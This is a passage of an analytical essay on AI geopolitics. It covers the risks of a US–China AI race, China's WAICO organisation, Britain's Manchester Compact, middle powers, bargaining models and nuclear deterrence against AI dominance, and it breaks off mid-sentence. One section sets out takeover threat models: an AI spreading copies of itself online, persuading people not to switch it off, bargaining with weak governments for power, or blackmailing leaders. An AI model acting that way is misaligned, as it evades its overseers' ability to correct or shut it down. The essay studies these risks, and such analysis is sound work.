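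However, the model assumes that leads come from luck, so no team can race to widen its lead, and that no rival can steal the leader's work or attack it. It also assumes that the leader always uses its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it talks of "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about control. A wide lead may also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result fits the fear that a desperate follower will take risks the leader wouldn't.

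### Comparing a race with a shared slow path

Whether a government should race depends on its alternatives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government values its own victory at 100, its rival's victory at 20 and a catastrophe at 0, where catastrophe includes both nuclear war and loss of control. The alternative to racing is a slow path that both sides follow together. If that path has a 95% chance of an outcome worth 70 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 66.5.

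If *p* is the chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, and *r* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, then racing is worth

(1 − *r*) × [100*p* + 20(1 − *p*)].

With a 60% chance of winning, the part in square brackets is 68, so racing becomes the worse choice once its risk of catastrophe passes about 2%. With a 90% chance it is 92, and the threshold is about 28%. Changing one assumption at a time moves these thresholds a lot:

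| Assumption | Threshold with a 60% chance of winning | Threshold with a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 28% |
| The rival's victory is worth 50 | 17% | 30% |
| The rival's victory is worth 0 | Racing is worse at any risk | 26% |
| Own victory has a one-in-three chance of ending in dictatorship at home, worth 20 | Racing is worse at any risk | 2% |
| The agreement has a one-in-five chance of failing, and the rival then wins | 16% | 38% |

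Two officials who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about whether to race, because the choice depends heavily on how confident they are of winning. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. The respondents weren't estimating the risk of a race between two states, but if both officials used 5% for that risk, the one who expected to win 60% of the time should prefer the shared path, and the one who expected to win 90% of the time should race.

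Fear of the rival can weaken the case for racing. As long as the shared path is available, an official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should be less willing to race than one who thinks it would be merely bad, because a race can be lost. Fear of the rival supports racing only when the agreement might fail or doesn't exist. Katzke and Futerman describe such a case. A government thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build.

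People who fear dictatorship at home should also be much warier of racing. If victory has a one-in-three chance of leading to dictatorship, the threshold falls from 28% to 2%, even for a government that is 90% sure of winning.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on whose interests count. In the original example, a government that was 90% sure of winning would accept a one-in-four risk of catastrophe for the whole world, including countries that had no part in the decision. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that an atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. As Katzke and Futerman recount, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who shares Compton's priorities would tolerate much less risk than a government that cares mainly about its own position.

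### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

The main reply to the case against racing is that a state which slows down alone only hands the lead to its rival. If the rival is certain to race, the example supports this. A government that holds back gets at most the 20 points for a rival's victory, while a government with a 60% chance of winning gets 68, before accounting for the risk of catastrophe in either case. Holding back is better only if joining the race would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than about 30% of what it would be if the rival raced alone. Tegmark's premise doesn't change this much, because if the rival's AI would escape control anyway, staying out of the race wouldn't save anyone.

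Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because each side races partly in response to the other. That is plausible, but slowing down first makes sense only if the rival is quite likely to follow. Suppose that a two-sided race has a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a race by the rival alone has a 10% risk. A government with a 60% chance of winning should then slow down first only if it sees at least a 75% chance that the rival will do the same.

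Competition between companies raises a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get there in 18 months. A rule that binds all three lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears.

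Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by going faster.

A state can do some useful things alone without giving up its lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend that it research ways to control AI and share what it learns, even with its rivals, since no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such steps could make a race less dangerous, though they wouldn't stop it.

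A mutual agreement is a different proposal, because neither side has to slow down unless the other does too. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Sceptics often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 5, 1, 3 and 0 for the same outcomes, which raises the threshold to 33%. Neither pair measured these values, but if the order of preferences is right, states don't need perfect verification before they agree.

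The hard part is showing that a state would prefer keeping the agreement to cheating on it. A state that raced while its rival held back would be nearly certain to win, and could even take some extra care. In the worked example it would get 100 points unless there was a catastrophe, compared with 66.5 for keeping the agreement. It would therefore do better by cheating unless that carried more than about a one-in-three risk of catastrophe. If victory also had a one-in-three chance of ending in dictatorship at home, and the government minded that, the threshold would fall to about 9%. Governments that expect a risk below their threshold are in a prisoner's dilemma after all. For them a common interest isn't enough, and the agreement would also need Bengio's other condition, a way to check that both sides comply, along with penalties large enough to deter cheating.

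## The case for rules made by all states

An agreement between the United States and China would subject more than 190 other governments to limits they had no part in setting. A coalition open to every democracy would exclude about half of those governments. The Chinese government says it wants all states to write the rules as equals, with the United Nations at the centre, even though it would have half the say in a two-power deal. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial economic or diplomatic influence that don't build the most capable AI, fear that others will set the rules without them.

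### China's position

China set out its principles in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which President Xi Jinping announced that October. Countries would have equal rights to develop AI whatever their "size, strength or social system" (quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). "Social system" covers one-party rule, so being an autocracy would be no reason for a country to have less access to AI or less say in its rules. China also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, which comes close to describing the entente Amodei proposed a year later. It wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice and supported talks within the UN on setting up an international institution.

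Premier Li Qiang followed in July 2025 with a thirteen-point action plan covering safety, data centres and technical standards. As Basu writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), the plan makes the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. China had already had some success at the UN, where in 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build their AI skills and infrastructure.

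The fullest statement so far is Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. Xi said AI must always stay under human control and spoke of preventing a "loss of control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but the obvious target is Washington, which defends its chip controls on national security grounds.

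The complaint has a reasonable basis. The chips that train a military system can also run a hospital's software, so a government that treats every technology with a military use as a security matter can deny poorer countries almost any technology. But Xi did not say how to tell when a security concern is real, and China has used its own limits on rare earths to bargain with the United States. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a specialist forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions reports that China may also restrict foreign access to its open-source models.

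China promised poorer states 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. A thousand places a year is not much for the whole developing world, but the competing American offer is mostly a sales pitch. Basu quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who said in New Delhi in February 2026 that Washington wanted the world to use American AI technology "from the bottom up".

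### What WAICO can do

China's main attempt to put these principles into practice is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries had signed by the end of the month. The 37 include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kenya and Iran, along with democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. The membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* does not include India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or any member of the European Union.

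The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It will match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, support joint research and open-source software, and help members align their rules and technical standards. Its Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. None of these tasks involves inspecting data centres, licensing models or penalising members. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding principles, but any member that disliked them could leave on a year's notice.

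The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, the minimum attendance is 20, and if only 20 attend and all of them vote, 14 can carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) With 37 members, the figures are 25 and 17. Fewer than half of the members could therefore pass a rule, even if China voted against it.

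On paper, WAICO is not a Chinese instrument. China is more likely to gain influence by hosting the organisation and paying for its projects. Members will pay fees on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, adjusted if necessary for what they can afford. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its Council approves.

The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to approve it and that there were 38 founding members by then. Two more ratifications would be enough for the organisation to start work, but three states would be too few to make it a world organisation.

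### Sovereignty, repression and influence

One objection is that sovereignty can shield repression. If each government may use AI at home as it likes, other governments have no standing to object when it tracks or silences dissidents, and Amodei's proposed taboo on AI-powered mass surveillance would count as interference. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and that it wants international norms to mirror the ones the Communist Party has set at home. WAICO's stated purposes include "ethical and trustworthy" AI, but Magliveras lists no duty to protect people from their own government.

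The Chinese initiative's answer is that respecting differences between countries makes broad agreement possible. This is partly right, because China will not sign a treaty that condemns how it is governed, and neither will most other autocracies. If the aim is to keep terrorists from building biological weapons, or to stop an AI system escaping human control, it makes sense to leave surveillance out, because those harms cross borders regardless of how governments treat their own citizens. But such an agreement would not protect people living under repressive governments, and the reasons for leaving surveillance out don't show that those people need no protection.

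China may also be using the language of equality to extend its own influence. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. At least one Chinese scholar, Di, openly recommends such a strategy, urging China in *China's AI Strategy* to use open-source technology and low prices to gain commercial and political influence in third countries. Basu worries that a Chinese language model could censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it. Open-weight models reduce this danger somewhat, because users can alter them, but a ministry that buys a finished service from a Chinese company may never check it for censorship.

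Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, suggests Taiwan as a test of how far China's support for "diversity" extends. Taiwan is developing a language model trained on its government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this.

China's defenders reply that developing countries had little voice before. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents WAICO as giving them more representation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broader case at the Shanghai conference. "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," he said of AI, quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Wang, who runs a government-backed Chinese research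 institute, told Semafor that having a choice was very important for the rest of the world. Washington also can't easily complain about the method. Basu, who is very critical of China, acknowledges that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to suit its own values and companies.

Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. That was no longer true after the July signatures, but signing doesn't show that a country shares Beijing's views. WAICO offers its signatories training and technology and asks for very little. Governments can also want more control over what their citizens read without being persuaded by China. Basu points out that India and Indonesia, which have both shut down the internet and blocked content, did so mainly for domestic reasons.

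### Britain's compact and Bengio's laboratories

Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November Burnham gave it a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

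- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

An autocracy could sign up to all of these guardrails without changing its political system. But Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which is an odd message for an honest broker to send to Beijing. The guardrails are also still too vague to enforce, because an inspector can't check whether AI "does what we want" until somebody defines a test. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's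 expertise to other countries. This may be the most useful part of the plan, since few governments can test a frontier model themselves.

Burnham wants international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids binding British companies to rules that nobody else follows. Britain is therefore asking other countries to accept principles it hasn't yet written into its own law.

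The G20's starting position isn't promising. Under the American presidency, it produced the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) in September, a document about growth, factories and jobs. Its objectives on workers' skills are voluntary. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a global compact on AI at the previous year's summit, which President Trump boycotted. Modi wanted people to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, much as Burnham does now. Deccan Herald noted at the time that Washington had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on global guardrails, but needs American and Chinese support.

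Yoshua Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* would give other countries a role beyond writing rules. It offers a "plan B" in case regulation fails and somebody builds or misuses a dangerous system. A network of non-profit laboratories would work on defences against rogue AI and on protecting democracy and human rights. The laboratories would be independent of any single government and operate under rules with an international and democratic mandate. With several laboratories, the failure or takeover of one wouldn't disable the whole defence or give all its power to a single group.

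This is closer in its values to Amodei's coalition than to WAICO, but it would spread control of AI much more widely. However, defences against a very capable AI system may require another one nearly as capable. If so, the laboratories would need chips and money on the scale of the leading companies, and strict security against theft. They could also become competitors in the race they were meant to make safer. A network that works only on ways to test and contain AI would be cheaper and less provocative, but less useful in an emergency.

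### What states without frontier AI can do

A middle power could try to build frontier AI itself, but it would start far behind in compute, and the gap would probably widen once AI did most AI research. Siding with one of the two leaders looks easier, but the patron would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. If, for illustration, the chances were 60% for winning, 80% for then keeping control and 90% for avoiding war, all three would happen together only about 43% of the time. Even if all three happened, the smaller ally could not resist a patron whose AI could overpower everyone else's.

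Middle powers therefore have good reason to press both leaders for limits. Their strongest leverage may be the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If Taiwan and the Netherlands withheld these, AI development would slow down everywhere. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, so it is very unlikely to threaten Washington. The United States is also organising its supply chain partners into a group called Pax Silica, based on shared economic and security interests. At present, Washington can use the supply chain against Beijing much more easily than smaller states can use it against Washington.

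Governments with large markets can also press for limits, since companies usually obey rules they must meet to keep selling there. The European Union hoped its AI Act would spread abroad in this way. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) is pessimistic about international rules and argues that lasting ones may come only out of a crisis. It finds that Europe's influence on other countries' technology laws, often called the Brussels effect, has yet to appear in AI. Many potential imitators have moved away from strict regulation or sought deals with the United States or China. Most major AI companies did agree to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests that the European market still influences them, but the code isn't binding.

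Part of the problem is that regulators have far less money than AI companies. Chatham House reports that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry analysts expected the companies with the largest data centres to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. Regulators also often have to rely on what developers tell them. Governments that fear losing access to AI are reluctant to regulate it, and they can't easily threaten to close their markets to a product that the supplier's government may withhold anyway. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* describes alarm outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model, shortly before Burnham took office.

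Poorer states' most secure source of influence is their vote. Every state has one in the General Assembly, and together developing countries can usually outvote the rich ones. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding, and states seeking consensus tend to remove whatever a powerful member dislikes. Magliveras sees the same weakness in the UN's newer efforts, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue that first met in July 2026, and expects neither to lead to binding law.

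All this leverage may also shrink. If American and Chinese companies automate much of the work they now buy abroad, they will need other countries' workers and firms less. Middle powers that want limits on AI are probably in a better position to ask for them now than in five years.

### Whether wide membership makes rules stick

Guterres's claim that every nation needs a seat at the table is partly moral. People everywhere would suffer from a loss of control, so it is unfair for two governments to decide how much of that risk to take. This holds even if wider participation doesn't make rules more effective. But most of the world's people live in autocracies and can't freely choose who would speak for them. Voting by state also weights people very unequally. Dominica, with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, would have as many votes in WAICO as China.

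The practical argument is that governments are more willing to follow rules they helped to make. That is plausible, but broad agreements on AI have mostly required little of governments. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The recommendation isn't binding, and the United States, which was outside UNESCO at the time, had not adopted it after rejoining in 2023.

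Sceptics conclude that only the states building frontier AI can make rules binding, but Chatham House's March study explains why those states might refuse. It considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for both the United States and China at present, because Washington can regulate its companies at home if it wants to and China can't accept outside access to secret model weights and training processes. China's objection is a serious obstacle to the third of Burnham's guardrails. The argument about Washington is weaker, because an American law can't slow down a Chinese developer and a government that feared a race would therefore have a reason to want an agreement. The two governments have since moved towards talks of their own.

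The sceptics are right that limits on training the most capable systems wouldn't stop developers in the United States or China if their own government refused to sign, even if every other state did. But an agreement between only those two wouldn't be enough for long, because developers could move to a country outside it and other states could eventually reach the level at which the leaders had stopped. Rules against misuse need wide support even sooner, since the best open-weight models are close behind the frontier and anyone can download them.

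The Carnegie study expects a "regime complex", a patchwork of institutions with different members and tasks, which would make the choice between two powers and all states less stark. A universal body could assess the science and share the benefits of AI, while a smaller group with the necessary skills and chips handled harder security questions. The danger is that rivals would then use whichever forum suits them. Chan and Alden, at the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 democracies and by China could split technical standards. They also worry that new mechanisms, including the UN's, could lack substance.

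The most practical step for middle powers may be to draft treaties in advance. Chatham House's March study recommends preparing texts, with agreed red lines, that governments could adopt quickly after an AI disaster had changed their minds. Britain could use the Manchester Compact for this even if Washington and Beijing decline to sign it in 2027. But the plan requires governments to survive the disaster with their authority intact, and they might not if the disaster is the loss of control that Burnham and Xi both mention.

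## The law of the jungle, or rule by the most capable AI

Diplomats have long used "the law of the jungle" to describe strong states doing as they like while weak ones have to put up with it. In AI, this would mean that no agreement binds anyone, and whoever has the most capable system decides for the rest. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* cites Vladimir Putin's statement that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Rendall and colleagues quote a similar claim by Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

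People who describe this scenario mostly expect it rather than recommend it. They make two claims, and either could be wrong. One is that a modest lead in AI would grow into dominance over everyone else. The other is that nobody could prevent this without a treaty that rivals don't trust each other enough to sign.

### Who would rule

The ruler could be a state. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy because no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy that it heads. A democracy might rule more gently than an autocracy, but people in other countries couldn't vote it out, so for them it would still be an autocracy.

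The ruler could also be a company or a small group of people. The historian Niall Ferguson worries about rivalry between AI companies as well as between states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares the leading American AI companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can restrain. Anthropic let more than 50 large organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find holes in their software. It presented this as a precaution, but Ferguson thinks it was really a threat to Anthropic's rivals. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have matched Mythos by June 2026, though, so Anthropic's advantage may not have lasted long.

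A company's lack of an army is a bigger problem for it than its competitors are. It needs a government's permission to operate, and the Trump administration showed how much that matters when it cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. A company or faction would therefore probably have to take over its own government first, perhaps in an AI-enabled coup. It would need much better AI than its country's police and army have, and its lead over foreign countries would matter less.

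Finally, the AI itself could rule. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It might spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggested that such a system could send its code to weak foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might accept the offer.

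The chance that AI will rule is very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is not an estimate of the chance that AI will rule, because an AI can seek power without getting it.

A single project could lead to any of these outcomes. Suppose a government pays a company to build a superintelligence. If the system obeys the government, the state rules. If it secretly obeys the head of the project, that person rules, and if it obeys nobody, the AI rules. Observers abroad might not be able to tell these cases apart until very late.

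### How a small lead could grow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean technological and other advantages big enough to allow complete world domination. He thought that whether anyone gets one depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If this takes decades, several projects will probably stay close together throughout. If it takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes months, either could happen.

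The usual reason to expect rapid AI progress is that AI will take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Experiments still take time and chips, so research wouldn't speed up nearly that much. But even a tenfold speed-up would bring progress close to the pace Aschenbrenner expects.

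This has begun on a smaller scale. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A tenfold speedup is a much bigger claim, but more than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

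*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats the automation of AI research as the single factor that overwhelmingly determines the outcome. If progress levels off before AI research is automated, the future becomes much harder to predict. Weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons or concentrate a great deal of power, but a small lead wouldn't grow by itself.

Faster progress can widen the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or 2⁶ = 64 times as capable. The ratio also reaches 64 if only the leader speeds up. It starts out twice as capable and doubles six times in half a year, while the rival doubles once. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has a unit for measuring AI capability.

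Whoever leads in AI then has to turn that lead into other kinds of power. Hacking is probably the quickest route, because an attacker needs to find only one of the holes that a defender has to find and close. Ferguson compares the months in which the United States had Mythos and China had nothing like it to August 1945 through August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Military power would take longer, since armies have to build the weapons AI designs. Economic power would come from AI that does the work of employees, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's wealth to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has.

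The atomic comparison also shows that a state with an advantage may not use it. For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it did not conquer the Soviet Union. Ferguson finds this restraint striking and doubts that Xi Jinping would count on the United States to show it again.

### What strength buys

Economists have modeled a world without enforceable rules. They did not have AI in mind, but their models help show when a lead in strength turns into dominance.

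Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied rivals who can seize and defend resources with nobody above them to keep order. Hirshleifer's examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and states struggling over the world's resources. Each side divides what it has between production and fighting. If the two sides have strengths *A* and *B*, the first side's share of the prize is

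*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ).

The result can mean either a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it, as Hirshleifer explained in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The exponent *m* measures how decisive strength is. At *m* = 0, strength makes no difference and each side gets half. At *m* = 1, a side with two-thirds of the strength gets two-thirds of the prize. When *m* is high, the stronger side gets nearly everything. The table applies the formula to a six-month lead.

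| Capability doubles every | Ratio of strengths | Leader's share at *m* = 0.5 | At *m* = 1 | At *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 94% |
| Three months | 4 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 99.6% |
| One month | 64 to 1 | 89% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

A leader can therefore dominate either by being far ahead or by competing in a field where even a small lead is decisive.

Hirshleifer also asked whether the rivalry could last. Suppose that each side always puts the same fraction of its resources into fighting, so that whatever it wins in one round becomes its strength in the next. If one side starts twice as strong as the other and *m* is 0.5, the ratio of their strengths falls to about 1.4 after one round and 1.2 after two, and continues towards equality. If *m* is 2, the ratio rises to 4, then 16, then 256, which leaves the weaker side with less than half a percent of the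 total. In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy lasts only if *m* is low enough and both sides keep enough income to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to what he calls "amorphy", a formless disorder.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts Hirshleifer's breaking point at *m* = 1 and argues that it comes from treating each side as a single actor. Real groups consist of people who would each prefer to leave the fighting to somebody else. When the model includes this reluctance, anarchy can last even when *m* is above 1, although it becomes easier to upset. An army of obedient machines wouldn't be reluctant, so the more of its fighting a state leaves to AI, the closer it comes to Hirshleifer's single actor.

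*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a jungle in which everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the weak hand over whatever the strong want without a fight. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by someone weaker. Suppose three states divide 100 units of electricity for data centres. The strongest can use at most 60 units, and the other two at most 30 each. The strongest then takes 60, the second takes 30, and the weakest gets the remaining 10.

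Piccione and Rubinstein show that this has several of the attractive properties of a competitive market. For example, it is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. But an outcome in which the strongest takes everything is also efficient. The weakest state gets its 10 units only because the others have had enough. Human rulers can consume only so much, but a state or an AI system that could always turn more electricity into more capability might never have enough, and the weaker states would then get nothing.

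Each model leaves out something important that a state with nuclear weapons can do. In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, a weak party can't make theft painful for a strong one, and in Hirshleifer's model, a losing side can't destroy its opponent.

### Nuclear weapons as an obstacle to dominance

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would keep their deterrent effect even against a superintelligence. He writes that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a minuscule economy, and before 1945 it would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had an ally. Today nobody can safely invade it. The United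 States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its own.

Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government facing conquest cares a great deal. In Hirshleifer's terms, nuclear weapons push *m* towards zero when a state's survival is threatened.

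A state could escape this only if AI let it destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop all of those that the rival launched. Fearon considers both very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%, and on average two survive. If AI raised the success rate to 99.9% per warhead, the attacker would still have almost a one-in-five chance of leaving at least one, and it couldn't be sure that the 99.9% figure was right.

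The defender can respond too, with decoys, random movements and control systems isolated from outside networks. If sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could follow them. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that bypasses such defences. Fearon expects most of these countermeasures to work even for a state without AGI.

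Aschenbrenner predicts the opposite, that AI would find the submarines and shoot down the missiles. Fearon's argument is more convincing as long as the lead is months or a few years, because both sides need factories and time to build anything, and the defender needs only a few of its warheads to survive. His case is weaker against a superintelligence decades ahead. He imagines an AI that takes over a country's leaders by manipulating or blackmailing them, and admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about it. Rendall and colleagues reply to his scepticism about superintelligence that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People before modern medicine, for example, could not have imagined viruses.

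Even if Fearon is right, many countries would remain exposed. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others would depend on allies who might not risk a nuclear war for them. A country that leads in AI could also take territory that its rival cares little about. Fearon himself mentions that AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

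Nuclear deterrence also protects states only from other states. It does not help against a group that seizes power at home, or against an AI system that has escaped, because such a system has no cities that a state could threaten in retaliation.

### Theft, factories and slow armies

A leader could also lose its advantage before it could use it. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If a rival stole the leader's newest model every three months and could run it equally well, a leader whose capability doubled monthly would never be more than eight times ahead. Legal copying has a similar but slower effect. Ferguson reports that Anthropic itself expected open-source models and foreign programmes to match Mythos within six to 18 months.

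But stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to run it on. A follower with a stolen copy and a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers or hackers. Theft therefore narrows the gap in the quality of each side's AIs more than the gap in their number, and the gap in number could be enough to keep the leader ahead.

Physical limits also slow the leader down. Ferguson lists advanced chip factories, lithography machines, electricity and a few hundred elite engineers among the constraints on the AI race. The United States leads in chips, but China generates more electricity and builds data centres faster. American forces used AI in their war with Iran in 2026, and the Pentagon said they struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks reports exaggerated AI's role, but he points out that by finding targets so fast, it also helped the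 Americans use up an alarming share of some kinds of munitions, which would take many months to replace. AI gave them no good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones.

Organisations also add delays. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. He suspects that the greatest military benefit of AI will go to whoever uses it to make their arms industry much more efficient, and that this depends more on government and society than on the AI.

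These obstacles make it unlikely that a lead of seven or eight months, at the present pace, would let the United States dominate China. The obstacles would matter less if AI could run factories and organisations with little human help. But someone would still have to build the first robot factories, and a rival would probably notice the construction.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Deterrence might prevent a bid for dominance even if rivals don't trust each other at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. The argument has three steps:

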